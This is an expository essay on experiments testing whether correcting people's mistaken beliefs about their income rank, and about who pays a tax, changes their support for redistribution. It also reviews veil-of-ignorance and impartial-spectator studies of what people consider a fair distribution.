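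Bublitz's experiment shows that results can depend on which error is most common in a country. In August 2015 she surveyed about 1,000 people in each of six countries: Brazil, France, Germany, Russia, Spain and the United States. The treatment slightly reduced support for government responsibility in Germany and Russia, where people underestimated their rank the most, and the change appeared to come from people who had underestimated their rank. Bublitz found no effect in the other four countries but warned that her samples were too small to rule one out. The treatment told people their true rank, but it also showed them a chart of the whole income distribution and the average incomes of several groups, so rank may not be what changed their answers.

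### Poorer than they thought, and less concerned

Hoy and Mager (2021), in *Why Are Relatively Poor People Not More Supportive of Redistribution?*, surveyed over 30,000 people in ten countries and told half of them their position in the national income distribution. People who learned that they were poorer than they thought became less concerned about inequality and no more supportive of redistribution. This conflicts with the much smaller Buenos Aires experiment, which suggests that poor people would ask for more if they knew they were poor.

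*Why are relatively poor people not more supportive of redistribution?*, a World Bank blog post by Christopher Hoy, gives more detail on five of the countries (India, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa). About 3,200 people in each country reported their household's income and size, guessed its place in the distribution, and said how much inequality they wanted. Half were told which fifth of the distribution they belonged to. Everyone then said whether the gap between rich and poor was too large and whether the government was responsible for closing it.

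The answers people gave before the treatment seemed to favor the self-interest theory. Poor people who knew they were in the bottom two fifths were 15 to 28 percentage points more likely to prefer low inequality than poor people who thought they were in the top two fifths. But poor people who learned that they had overestimated their position became 3.9 to 6.7 points less likely to say that the gap was too large, the opposite of what the earlier answers suggested. Their views on whether the government should close the gap did not change. Poor people who had already guessed correctly did not change their views on either question.

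The American Economic Association's *Against their financial interests* (2021) reports that when people in the poorest two fifths learned their position, their concern about inequality fell in seven of the ten countries. In Spain, 70.6% of those who learned their position said the gap was too large, compared with 78.5% of those who received no information.

The contrast between the two sets of answers shows why surveys that only compare people with different perceived ranks can mislead. People who think they are poor may also differ from people who think they are in the middle in other ways, such as their politics or whom they know, and these differences remain after a researcher corrects their beliefs about rank. Comparing different people can therefore give the wrong picture of the function *d*, which describes what one person would say at different perceived ranks.

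Hoy and Mager's explanation is that people use their own standard of living as a benchmark for what is acceptable for others. In the country of twenty households from the previous section, a household with $30,000 thinks eight households have less, but only four do. Suppose its members think they live decently and worry about anyone who lives on less. When they learn their true rank, they have half as many households to worry about. They also learn that their standard of living, which they thought was fairly ordinary, is poor for their country, and they know from experience that it is bearable. Both discoveries can make inequality seem less serious.

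Self-interest has the opposite effect, because the household now has reason to expect more money from redistribution. If the two effects are about equally strong, concern about inequality will fall while support for government action stays the same, as Hoy and Mager found.

The Fehr–Schmidt model, in which people dislike income gaps most when others have more, does not easily explain this result. Someone who learns that more households are richer than she thought should, if anything, become more troubled by the gap. Hoy says that he and Mager modified the model to show how benchmarking could lead people to respond as they did. The benchmarking theory also fits the details fairly well. In the five countries Hoy described, the fall in concern came mainly from the poorest fifth. In all of them except Morocco, it came from people who had said beforehand they preferred low inequality. These people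 had the most reason to worry about those they thought were below them.

Another possible explanation is that people who receive unwelcome news about their position protect their self-respect by deciding that position matters less, which would also lower concern. To separate this from benchmarking, researchers could ask people before and after the correction how many households they think are poor and how badly those households live. Both answers should change if benchmarking is the cause, but neither has to if people are protecting their self-respect.

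The Buenos Aires and ten-country studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. In Argentina, low-income respondents were thinking about a cash program that might soon pay them, while Hoy and Mager asked about government responsibility in general. A specific payment probably brings self-interest to mind more readily. The face-to-face correction in Buenos Aires may also have been more memorable than a line in an online survey. But only about 330 people in Buenos Aires had overestimated their rank, and the result depended heavily on controls. Hoy and Mager's evidence deserves more weight on the general question of whether poor people want more redistribution once they know they are poor. Its main limitation is that the respondents, at least in the five countries Hoy described, were internet users, who were younger and more often male than the population.

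### The average across experiments

*Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* (Ciani, Fréget and Manfredi, 2021), an OECD paper, combines results from 84 information treatments in 36 studies, which reduces the influence of any one sample. Some treatments gave people general facts about inequality in their society, while others told them their own position.

General facts had a sizeable effect on how unequal people thought their society was and how much it concerned them, but only a small effect on how much redistribution they wanted. The OECD's *How does inequality shape the demand for redistribution?* (2021), which draws on the same analysis, reports that when a treatment raised concern by one standard deviation, support for redistribution rose by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

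The average effect of telling people their own rank was close to zero and precisely estimated. This average is weak evidence about motives, because opposite responses could cancel out, so Ciani and colleagues looked separately at people who had overestimated and underestimated their position. After the correction, those who had overestimated it asked for more redistribution and those who had underestimated it asked for less, as self-interest predicts, but both changes were small on average. These estimates may still be somewhat too large, because only some of the studies reported results for the two groups separately, and researchers are more likely to report such a split when they find an effect.

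A more recent review, by Marino and colleagues (2024), counted results instead of averaging them. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review covered 185 results from 59 studies. In 63% of cases, information about inequality had no statistically significant effect on support for redistribution. It raised support in 23% and lowered it in 14%. This kind of count exaggerates how often information has no effect, because small studies miss real effects. If information never had any effect, chance would produce significant results only about 5% of the time at the usual threshold, far below the 37% the review found. Journals' preference for striking results may account for some of the excess, but information probably does change people's views in some settings, and not always in the same direction.

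Blesse and colleagues then used the 63% figure as an information treatment in a survey of about 3,000 Germans. Hearing it raised the share who thought that information about inequality typically has no effect on support for redistribution from 46% to 63%, but people remained just as willing to have the government provide such information. Because the researchers asked about beliefs again after the treatment, they could tell that people had taken in the figure and still wanted the same thing. Experiments on income rank can separate *u* from *d* in the same way, by asking people for their perceived rank again after the treatment.

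### Why corrections change so little

One possible reason is that people do not trust the figures or do not care about them. The German experiment suggests this is not the full explanation. When Fehr and colleagues returned a year later, people who had not received any information were willing to pay €5.75 on average, out of a maximum of €10, to learn their national rank. Those who had learned their rank the year before had often told their families. Untreated people's beliefs moved almost as much when someone else in their household had received the information as they would have if they had received it themselves. Hoy and Mager's respondents must also have given the figures some weight, since the figures made them less concerned about inequality.

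People forgot much of what they learned. A year later, each percentage point of correction had moved perceived national rank only about 0.15 points closer to the truth. Someone who had learned that she ranked 20 points higher than she thought would place herself about 3 points higher than if nobody had told her. Incomes change from year to year, so the old figure may also have become less relevant. This fading limits how much a one-time correction can change public opinion, but it cannot explain why the effects are small in surveys where people answer policy questions a few minutes after learning their rank.

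Distrust of government could keep people from asking the state for more when they learn that they are poor. In Bublitz's survey, people who learned that they were poorer than they thought reported less trust in government, while their trust in other people and in the media did not change noticeably. They may have blamed the government for their position and then hesitated to give it more money to redistribute. The OECD chapter reports mixed evidence on whether distrust lowers support for redistribution. Kuziemko and colleagues found that information about inequality lowered Americans' trust in government, and that prompting people to doubt its integrity reduced their demand for redistribution. But when another researcher raised Americans' trust with an article praising public officials, support for redistribution did not change much.

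Rank may also be the wrong fact to correct, since a selfish person's preferred tax rate depends on mean income, which rank does not reveal. A woman who thought 40% of households were richer than hers, and learns that 70% are, will probably conclude that average income is higher than she believed. How much higher depends on how rich she imagines those households to be. If she thinks most of them have only slightly more than she does, she may hardly change the tax rate she asks for. A study could therefore find no effect even if its participants were selfish and believed everything the interviewer told them.

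The remaining possibility is that where people think they stand has only a modest influence on what they want. The Buenos Aires figures allow a rough test. The poorest fifth of households scored 0.54 on support for helping the poor and the richest fifth 0.43, while their average perceived positions were less than two deciles apart. If perceived position explained the whole difference in support, each perceived decile would change support by about 0.06. The poorest fifth overestimated their position by about three deciles, so fully believing a correction would raise their support by about 0.17, to 0.71. A similar upward correction would lower the richest fifth's support to about 0.26. The gap in support between the two groups would then grow from 0.11 to 0.45.

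The combined evidence doesn't suggest shifts that large, even if people accept only half of what they hear. Most of the disagreement between rich and poor therefore probably comes from something other than their beliefs about rank. For example, poorer people are more likely to have lost a job or to fear losing one, and they know this whether or not they know their percentile. The calculation is rough because it assumes that support changes evenly with perceived rank, which was not quite true in Buenos Aires.

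Small average effects mean that most people would give much the same answer about redistribution if they knew their rank, but their answers can still depend on their position. In Denmark, Hvidberg and colleagues found that showing people their true position shifted their views on how fair income differences are. A respondent who sincerely cites fairness as her reason for supporting or opposing a tax may therefore have based her idea of what is fair partly on a mistaken belief about her rank.

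## What do tax surveys measure when people misjudge what a tax would cost them?

To judge a particular tax, a person needs to know their own rank, who pays the tax, and at what rate. They can be wrong about any one of these while being right about the others.

### Three mistakes about one tax

Suppose a couple earns $40,000 a year in a country where the median household earns $50,000. Four in ten households earn less than they do. The government taxes income above $50,000 at 20%, and it proposes to raise the rate to 25% and share the extra revenue equally among all households. Households in the richer half earn $74,000 on average, so they would each pay about $1,200 more, enough to give every household $600. The couple would pay nothing and receive $600. If they care only about money, they should support the increase.

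A pollster tells the couple about the $600 and describes the proposal as a higher tax on "the richer half of households". The couple believe their rank is 60%, so they think they would have to pay. They conclude that the tax must start below their income, perhaps at $25,000. They expect to pay an extra 5% on the $15,000 they earn above that, or $750, and they say no.

Now suppose they know their rank, but the pollster mentions only "people with high incomes" and they think the tax starts at $20,000. They expect to pay $1,000 more, so they say no again. Telling them their rank would not help. If the pollster had mentioned the $50,000 threshold, they would have known they were exempt even if they were wrong about their rank.

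A wrong belief about current tax rates can change people's answers even when they ignore their own gain. Suppose the couple think 30% is the fair rate on income above $50,000. The actual rate is 20%, so they should support a rise to 25%. But if they believe the rate is already 35%, they will oppose any increase, although their idea of fairness is the same.

### Rank and the tax schedule

Several experiments on tax preferences correct only people's mistakes about their income rank. Fernández-Albertos and Kuo (2015), *Income Perception, Information, and Progressive Taxation*, told some Spaniards their true rank and found that this affected how steeply they wanted tax rates to rise with income. The effect appeared both among people who learned they were poor and among people who already thought they were. An earlier version, Fernandez-Albertos and Kuo (2013), *Relative Income, Information, and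 Progressive Taxation*, describes the experiment in detail. In an online survey in July 2012, the researchers listed four monthly household incomes, from €1,200 to €10,000, and asked what percentage each household should pay in tax.

Among people who answered these questions before any mention of rank, 82% wanted some progressivity. On average, they wanted the rate at €10,000 to be six times the rate at €1,200. The average ratio was 6.4 among those who believed they were in the poorer half and 5.4 among those who believed they were in the richer half. Perceived rank predicted the ratio people wanted, but true rank did not.

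Only people who had placed themselves in the poorer half and learned that they were even poorer asked for a steeper tax schedule as a result. People who had placed themselves in the richer half did not change their answers significantly, whether they learned that they were richer or poorer than they had thought. Support for redistribution in general did not change either.

However, this effect depends on which group the informed people are compared with. Some respondents guessed their rank before the tax questions but never learned whether they were right. Guessing alone led those who thought they were poor to ask for a flatter schedule. Informed people wanted steeper rates than this group, but not significantly steeper rates than people who answered the tax questions first. The information seems mainly to have undone the effect of being asked to guess. Fernandez-Albertos and Kuo left open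 why guessing had any effect. The experiments in Buenos Aires and Germany also asked everyone to guess their rank before the policy questions. Their comparisons between informed and uninformed people are still fair, but the uninformed answers may differ from what people would say without first guessing their rank.

The Spanish result is also hard to explain by personal tax bills. A respondent already knows whether she earns closer to €1,200 or €10,000 a month, so learning her rank changes how many people she thinks are richer than she is, but not what she would pay under the rates she proposes.

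Stating the threshold in money may also explain a recent result from Peru. *Perceptions of own social class and local affluence* (Olivera and Villa-Paro, 2026) reports an experiment in Lima from late 2021 that used the national statistics institute's five income-based classes. About 70% of respondents placed themselves in too high a class. Correcting people who had overrated themselves by at least two classes raised their support for reducing inequality, but not for a tax on wealth above one million soles (about $260,000). Most people probably knew they had far less than that, whatever class they thought they belonged to, so the correction gave them no new reason to expect a gain or a loss from the tax.

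### Who pays the estate tax?

Correcting beliefs about who pays a tax can have a much larger effect. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans online in 2011 and 2012. Roughly half saw their place in the income distribution, what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980, and a chart in which growth was faster when top tax rates were high. They also saw a slide explaining that only the largest 0.1% of estates paid the estate tax, which the government charges on what people leave when they die.

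The information raised the share of people who called inequality a very serious problem by 10 percentage points, from 28.5%. Support for higher taxes on millionaires rose by only 5 points, from 74%, but support for a higher estate tax rose by 36 points, from 17%.

Americans knew much less about the estate tax than about income tax. In survey figures from a 2006 paper by Joel Slemrod, cited by Kuziemko and colleagues, 82% of respondents wanted to abolish the estate tax, and 49% thought most families had to pay it. When Kuziemko's team asked uninformed respondents to pick the share of people whose estates pay the tax, only 12% chose correctly from seven options, slightly fewer than random guessing would produce. For income tax, people in a pilot survey guessed that taxpayers in the top bracket paid 29.1% of their income on average, close to the actual 26.4%.

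Part of the 36-point rise came from persuasion. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested two versions of the estate-tax slide alone. The original, which had a picture of a mansion and a line about how the tax could help "level the playing field", raised support by 29 points. A plain version, which gave the facts in four sentences, raised it by 11. Even so, the share of people who knew how many estates pay the tax rose slightly more with the plain version (37.5 points) than with the original (31.6 points).

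The 11-point rise is therefore the better estimate of what correcting the mistake does. It is still a large effect, because if the dry version changed only the minds of people who learned the right answer from it, about three in ten of them switched. Among the 145 people who answered again a month later, the effect of the full treatment was 34 points at first and still about 20 after the month.

People who change their answers about the estate tax after learning that almost nobody pays it may do so for selfish or unselfish reasons. Someone who thinks most families pay the tax may oppose it because she expects her own children to pay. She may also think it unfair to tax an ordinary family's house, which she could believe even without children or a house of her own. Learning that almost nobody pays removes both objections. Researchers could separate the two motives by asking people beforehand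 whether they expect their own family to pay, then comparing those who do with those who think only other ordinary families will.

### Were supporters of the 2001 tax cuts mistaken?

In 2001, President George W. Bush persuaded Congress to pass large tax cuts that gave most to the rich. In a CBS News poll that April, 51% of Americans favored the plan, although 55% thought rich people would benefit most. In *Homer Gets a Tax Cut*, Bartels (2003) tried to explain this support with a 2002 national election survey of 1,511 people. Of the roughly three quarters of respondents who knew that the gap between rich and poor had grown, most thought this was bad, and most still supported the cuts.

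People who thought their own taxes were too high were more likely to support the tax cuts, while beliefs about whether the rich paid too little made almost no difference. The same pattern held even for abolishing the estate tax. Bartels concluded that most supporters cared about inequality but failed to connect it with tax policy.

Kuziemko and colleagues later found some evidence for this idea. They asked people to draw up a budget for a poor family, then showed them how the minimum wage and food stamps affected such a family's income. Support for both policies rose, but support for taxing the well-off, which would help pay for food stamps, did not rise consistently.

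Arthur Lupia and three colleagues used the same survey to challenge Bartels's conclusion in 2007. They found that among conservatives and Republicans, people who knew more about politics supported the cuts more. If ignorance fully explained support for the cuts, support should have fallen with knowledge in these groups too. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva also found that information changes policy views differently depending on people's politics. But the 2007 reply does not show what uninformed conservatives would have said if they had known more, because people who follow politics closely differ from others in many ways and are more likely to know what their party's leaders want them to support.

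It is also unclear whether middle-income supporters of the 2001 to 2003 tax cuts misjudged their own interest. According to projections that Bartels cites, the cuts would reduce federal taxes in 2010 by 25% for the richest 1% and by 10% for the bottom 95%. A selfish person in the bottom 95% should prefer a 10% cut to none, unless she expects to lose more through worse public services or higher taxes later. She could get that calculation wrong even if she knew her exact income rank. Someone who would rather have given the whole cut to the poor might also have supported the plan, because the pollster offered only this plan or none.

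Beliefs about rank may still affect how heavily taxed people feel. In *Information of income position and its impact on perceived tax burden*, Eiji Yamamura asked Japanese respondents in October 2018 how heavy their tax burden was, and asked again two weeks later. Before the second round, about 2,300 of them were told how their income ranked in their prefecture, in their age group and among people with the same education, while about 1,100 others were not. People who learned that they had placed themselves too high reported a heavier burden than before, although their taxes had not changed. Those who had placed themselves too low did not report a lighter one, and support for redistribution hardly changed in either group.

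The effect on perceived burden was probably small. The study reports a rise of 0.31 to 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each 1% of error, but at that rate an error of 20% would produce a rise larger than the scale allows. The numbers make sense if they refer to an error as wide as the whole income distribution. Someone who placed herself 30 percentile points too high would then rate her burden about a tenth of a point higher.

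Bartels found that people who feel overtaxed favor tax cuts, so telling a woman that she is poorer than she thought could make her feel overtaxed and want lower taxes. In the flat-tax model, self-interest would lead her to want higher taxes. The two responses may partly cancel out, which may be another reason why correcting people's beliefs about their rank has so little effect on average.

### Expecting to become richer

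People may also answer a tax question with their future income in mind. In a 1999 *Newsweek* poll that Bartels mentions, 1% of Americans said they were wealthy, and another 41% thought it very or somewhat likely that they would be one day.

Bénabou and Ok showed in 2001 that a person with a below-average income can oppose redistribution for this reason without making a mistake. In their model, the tax has to last long enough for future income to matter, and people cannot be too afraid of risk. People who earn more today must also expect to earn more tomorrow, but each extra dollar today must add less to expected future income the richer a person already is.

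In the five-household society from the first section, for example, incomes are 5, 15, 20, 30 and 130 (thousands of dollars), and only the richest household is above the mean of 40. Suppose that next year these households can expect, on average, 14, 36, 42, 48 and 60. The mean is still 40, but three of the five households expect to be above it. If they vote today on a flat tax that starts next year, these three, a majority, will want a rate of zero.

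The household with 20 today expects a total of 62 over the two years, while the mean total is 80. If the same rate applies in both years, the household's preferred rate under the formula in the first section is 1 − 62/80, or 22.5%, compared with 50% for this year alone.

These expectations can all be correct only because the richest household expects its income to fall from 130 to 60. If it stays at 130 and total income does not grow, the other four households will have 70 to share, so the two that expect 42 and 48 cannot both be right. If every household instead closes the same fraction of the gap between its income and the mean, those below the mean stay below it and still gain from redistribution. For example, if each closes half the gap, the household with 20 rises to 30, which is still below the mean of 40.

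The 41% in the *Newsweek* poll could therefore all be right if they meant a comfortable income, or if they were rich at different times, but they could not all be in the richest 1% at once. Risk also weakens the argument. A household that expects 42 on average might have an equal chance of 10 or 74, and it may want a tax that protects it from the bad outcome even if the tax costs it a little on average.

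Knowing where a tax starts limits how much people's hopes of becoming richer can affect their view of it. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that these hopes may become irrelevant to views of the estate tax once people learn that only one estate in a thousand pays it. A person who knows this can object out of self-interest only if they expect to leave or inherit one of the largest estates in the country.

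### What a yes or no can reveal

Support for redistribution depends heavily on whether the question mentions people's own taxes. Bellani and Bledow (2025), in *Top vs. Bottom*, report that 77% of uninformed respondents in a German survey from fall 2020 thought the state should reduce inequality, but only 31% were willing to pay more income tax for this purpose. Some of the rest may have been selfish. But a nurse who thinks the rich should pay can consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second, as can someone who would gladly pay her share but overestimates how much it would be.

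Answers also depend on whom people have in mind. Bellani and Bledow asked some respondents to estimate the income share of the richest tenth of households and asked others about the poorest tenth. Among people who overestimated their own rank, those asked about the richest tenth were 9.5 percentage points more likely to support a higher income tax, although they had been given no facts. Across the whole sample, the effects of such prompts faded within a year.

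People's answers also depend on how much they trust the government. When Kuziemko and colleagues prompted Americans to doubt the government's integrity, support fell for food stamps and public housing but not for the minimum wage, perhaps because employers pay it directly to workers. A person who wants the poor to have more may therefore oppose a tax because she doubts the money would reach them.

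Stantcheva's US surveys suggest that fairness and trust in government matter more to many people than personal gain. In one experiment, a video about who gains and who loses from progressive taxes raised support for them, while a video about their effect on the economy did little. These results show how people justify their answers, and probably much of why they give them. But people who expect to lose from a tax have a motive to find it unfair, and in the Danish experiment, people's views of fairness shifted when they learned their true position.

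A person's yes or no to a tax question shows whether she would accept the tax given what she believes about it, which helps predict how she would vote next week. To learn more about her values, a researcher would have to tell her the threshold at which the tax starts, the current rate, what her household would pay and where the money would go, then check that she believed it.

Suppose the couple with $40,000 hear all this and still say no. They know they are turning down $600, so the immediate cost to them cannot be the reason. They may think the tax is unfair, distrust the government or expect to earn far more in a few years. A researcher can ask which. If they switch to yes, their earlier answer rested on a mistake, but the new one is harder to interpret because they may think the tax is fair or may just want the $600.

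## What do people choose when their own position is hidden or not at stake?

To find out whether the couple with $40,000 think the tax is fair or just want the $600, a researcher could have them choose a rule from behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which household in the society will be theirs. The researcher could also make them impartial spectators, who divide money among other people and receive none of it. In both cases, they can't base their choice on which rule favors people in their position.

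### Harsanyi, Rawls and the unknown position

The economist John Harsanyi set out the first version of the veil argument in 1953 and 1955, before it had that name. He imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the one she picked. In a society of *n* people, where *u*(*y*) is the utility of living on an income of *y*, her expected utility is

(*u*(*y*₁) + *u*(*y*₂) + … + *u*(*y*ₙ)) / *n*.

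If a person has an equal chance of being any member of a society, her expected utility is the average utility of its members. In the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person maximizes expected utility, so she will choose the society with the highest average utility even if she cares only about herself.

An extra dollar is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so Harsanyi's chooser, who maximizes average utility rather than average income, will give up some average income for more equality. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, takes Harsanyi to assume that choosers do not mind risk, and predicts that they would want the largest total income. That prediction holds only if an extra dollar is worth the same at every income.

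Rawls gave the veil its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. The people behind his veil do not know their wealth, talents or values, or what kind of society they live in. Davies explains in *John Rawls and the “Veil of Ignorance”* that someone who knew that 90% of the population was Catholic could gamble on rules that reward Catholics, and Rawls wanted to exclude such gambles. He argued that a chooser with no probabilities to go on should make the worst position as good as possible. This rule, known as maximin, leads to his difference principle, which allows inequalities of income only if they benefit the people who have least. Critics doubt that choices made in such ignorance have the moral authority Rawls gave them.

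The two rules lead to different choices for the five-household society from the first section, with incomes of 5, 15, 20, 30 and 130 (thousands of dollars). In the simplified tax model, a 50% tax leaves the households with 17.5, 22.5, 25, 30 and 80. An 87.5% tax leaves them with about 20.3, 21.6, 22.2, 23.4 and 35.9. Rawls's chooser prefers the higher tax because it leaves the poorest household with 20.3 instead of 17.5.

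Harsanyi's chooser needs to know how much utility each income brings. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, the 50% tax gives her the same expected utility as a guaranteed income of 29.8, and the 87.5% tax the same as a guaranteed 24.1. She therefore prefers the 50% tax. If she could pick any rate, she would pick about 44%.

A more cautious person could follow Harsanyi's reasoning and still choose the higher tax, but only if she would accept a certain income of about 23 over an even chance of 20 or 40. By contrast, a person who always follows Rawls's rule must refuse any gain to everyone else, however large, if it costs the poorest household a dollar. For someone who cares only about her own prospects, that amounts to infinite risk aversion, which is why utilitarians have dismissed the rule as unrealistic.

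Hörisch points out that the objection depends on the chooser being selfish. A person who also dislikes inequality between other people might choose an equal society even if risk did not bother her. Rawls's defense was instead that the odds behind his veil are unknown. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that attitudes to such ambiguous risks help explain people's political preferences. If so, veil choices would depend on temperament even without stated odds. Participants in laboratory experiments usually know the odds, so those experiments come closer to testing Harsanyi's veil than Rawls's.

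### Choices behind a laboratory veil

In a 1987 study by Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey, groups chose a principle for distributing income, and real payments depended on the choice. According to Hörisch's summary, no group chose to maximize the lowest income. The most popular principle was to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

That principle looks like a compromise between Harsanyi and Rawls, but how much it redistributes depends on how high the minimum is set. In the five-household society, a guaranteed income of 15 requires a tax of about 36%, and a guaranteed income of 20 requires 75%. Two groups could therefore choose the same principle and want very different taxes.

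When individuals choose alone, the share who follow Rawls varies widely between experiments. Hörisch cites two studies with paid decisions in which 19% and 20% of participants chose in line with the difference principle. In a study by Mitchell and colleagues with no money at stake, between 65% and 83% did. Rebecca Curtis asked people to divide $3 between the higher and lower scorer in a test of motor skill. When they knew which scorer they were, 13% followed maximin, compared with 52% when they did not.

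Differences in how much equality reduces the total probably explain part of this variation. Curtis's participants were sharing a fixed sum, so an equal split did not reduce it. Fewer people choose equality when it makes the average person poorer.

### Caution or concern for other people?

Someone who chooses an equal society behind a veil of ignorance may care about the poor, or may only fear being poor themselves. In November 2005, Hörisch ran an experiment with 167 students at the University of Mannheim to separate these motives. The students decided how many of 12 points, worth a euro each, one person should give to another who had none. Half of every point given was lost. Giving nothing therefore produced the largest total, with 12 points for one person and 0 for the other. Giving eight points left them with 4 each.

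This decision had three versions. In the first, students knew they were the person with the points. In the second, they chose behind a veil, with an even chance of being either person. In the third, they had the same even chance of receiving either amount, but there was no second person to receive the other amount. A purely selfish student should make the same choice in the second and third versions, because her own risk is identical.

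| Average points given | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing they had the points | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Behind the veil | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Alone, with the same risk | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

The veil more than doubled the average gift. But students gave up almost as much when they were only insuring themselves, even though each point they gave up lowered their own expected payment by a quarter of a euro. Men gave up almost the same amount in both cases. Women gave up 1.3 points more behind the veil, a difference too large to attribute to chance, although only 40 women made the veil decision.

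The averages hide changes in both directions. Of the 131 students who chose both alone and behind the veil, 35% gave more when another person was involved and 21% gave less. Apparently some people want more equality when others are affected, and some want less waste. Only 18 students chose the equal split behind the veil, and at least 14 of them had not insured themselves fully when alone, so extreme caution cannot explain why most of these students chose as Rawls recommended. In the published version of the study, the same economist, now writing as Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), concluded that many participants wanted equality for its own sake as well as for insurance.

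In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Ruben Durante, Louis Putterman and Joël van der Weele compared choices made behind a veil that hid people's own position with choices that involved no personal risk. They had 336 Brown University students, in groups of 21, each choose a flat tax. Pre-tax payments followed the US income distribution and ran from 11 cents to $100, with an average of $19.80. The tax revenue, minus a loss in some sessions, went to everyone in equal shares. The researchers then drew one student at random and applied the tax that student had chosen.

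The students first chose as outsiders. Each knew that if the draw picked her, she would receive about $20 and her tax would apply only to the other 20 students. In most sessions she also had to pay to raise the tax, up to $1 for every 10 percentage points. Even in those sessions, students chose a positive tax about three quarters of the time and gave up $2.25 on average to reduce inequality among other people. Next they chose behind a veil, knowing that they would receive one of the unequal incomes but not which one.

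When chance alone determined incomes, outsiders with no stake in the outcome chose an average tax of 49.3%, and people behind the veil, who did not know their own position, chose about 5 points more. The increase is consistent with a desire for insurance, but most of the support for redistribution was also present among outsiders, who had nothing to insure. This is the best evidence that people do not choose equality out of caution alone.

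Choices changed little on average when Hörisch removed the other person and left only risk, and also when Durante and colleagues removed the risk and left only other people. These results seem to conflict, but both make sense if either insuring oneself or caring about others is enough to produce a moderate amount of equality, and the two motives do not simply add up, perhaps because people with their own income to protect think less about everyone else's. In that case, a researcher cannot measure how much someone cares about others by subtracting the insurance she would buy for herself from what she chooses behind a veil.

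Estimates from the Brown experiment suggest that when both motives are present, insuring oneself against a low income matters more than reducing inequality. The average student would give up about 2% of her expected payment to reduce the spread of her own possible incomes by a tenth, but only about 0.4% to reduce inequality in the group by a tenth. These figures are averages over decisions about several kinds of income, and students cared more about the lowest earner when incomes depended on luck.

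### Dilemmas about lives

In moral dilemmas, reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance tends to move people toward saving the greater number. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019), some participants reasoned this way before they answered an ordinary version of the dilemma. They then made more utilitarian choices than the other participants in a classic philosophical problem, a medical case and a policy question about self-driving cars. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

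Suppose a hospital can save either nine patients or one. In Harsanyi's reasoning, a person imagines having an equal chance of being any of the ten, which gives them a 90% chance of survival if the hospital saves the nine and a 10% chance if it saves the one. Rawls's rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off doesn't favor either option, because the worst-off patients die either way. A preference for saving the nine is therefore weak evidence of which rule people would apply to incomes, where the worst-off person can have more under one option than another.

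The risk objection applies to these dilemmas too, since people might just be calculating their own chances. Huang and colleagues reported that neither probabilistic reasoning nor simply taking other people's perspectives could explain the effect. Participants also gave their final answers about the ordinary dilemma, in which they no longer imagined an equal chance of being each person affected. Thinking impartially for a moment seems to have changed what they thought was right.

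During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues tested veil-of-ignorance reasoning on a choice in which people had an obvious stake. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, they asked online samples of 414 and 1,276 people whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger patient. Older participants opposed favoring the young in the ordinary version but supported it when they imagined not knowing whether they were young or old. Researchers have since used the same kind of reasoning to choose principles for an AI assistant, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*.

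### Dividing other people's earnings

A person choosing between income distributions from behind a veil is not usually told how anyone got their money. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought this was a serious flaw in Rawls's method. As Davies explains, Nozick held that people have a right to what they have worked for, and that a government may not take it merely to make the distribution look fairer. Spectator experiments can test whether ordinary people also care where incomes come from.

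Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared spectators in the United States and Norway. Each spectator was matched with two real workers who had done an online task, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. The spectator could leave the earnings as they were, equalize them or choose something in between. In one version, a lottery had decided the earnings, and in another, the first worker had earned more by being more productive. In a third version, a lottery again decided the earnings, but giving the second worker $1 took $2 from the first.

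Inequality here is the difference between the two workers' final incomes divided by their sum. It ranges from 0 if both get the same to 1 if one keeps everything. With two people, it serves as the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that spectators accepted more inequality when it reflected productivity than when it reflected luck, by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect in the United States and a barely detectable one in Norway.

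The same research group later ran the experiment in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, and published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. *Fairness Across the World*, an earlier version (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 65,000 spectators and finds that people worldwide care far more about the source of inequality than about the cost of reducing it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, spectators on average left inequality at 0.366 when it came from luck and 0.678 when it came from productivity. When it came from luck but redistribution wasted half of what it took, the average was 0.417.

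A simple model shows what such a choice can reveal. In slides on the project, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Across the World*, let *m* be the income that a spectator thinks is fair for the worker who started with nothing. If redistribution is free, she has no reason to give that worker anything other than *m*. If it is costly, she gives

*m* × *β*/(*β* + 1),

where *β* is the weight she puts on fairness compared with waste. Someone who thinks $2 is fair and has a *β* of 3 would ideally give $1.50. The weak response to costs in the experiment suggests that most people's *β* is large. In a tax survey, by contrast, a respondent's own gain or loss would also affect the answer.

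Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers compared randomly chosen groups to estimate how common different views of fairness are. People count as egalitarians if they split the money equally even when one worker had produced more, and as libertarians if they left the inequality in place even when a lottery had caused it. The rest are meritocrats, who accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck. Il Sole 24 Ore puts the worldwide shares at about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians.

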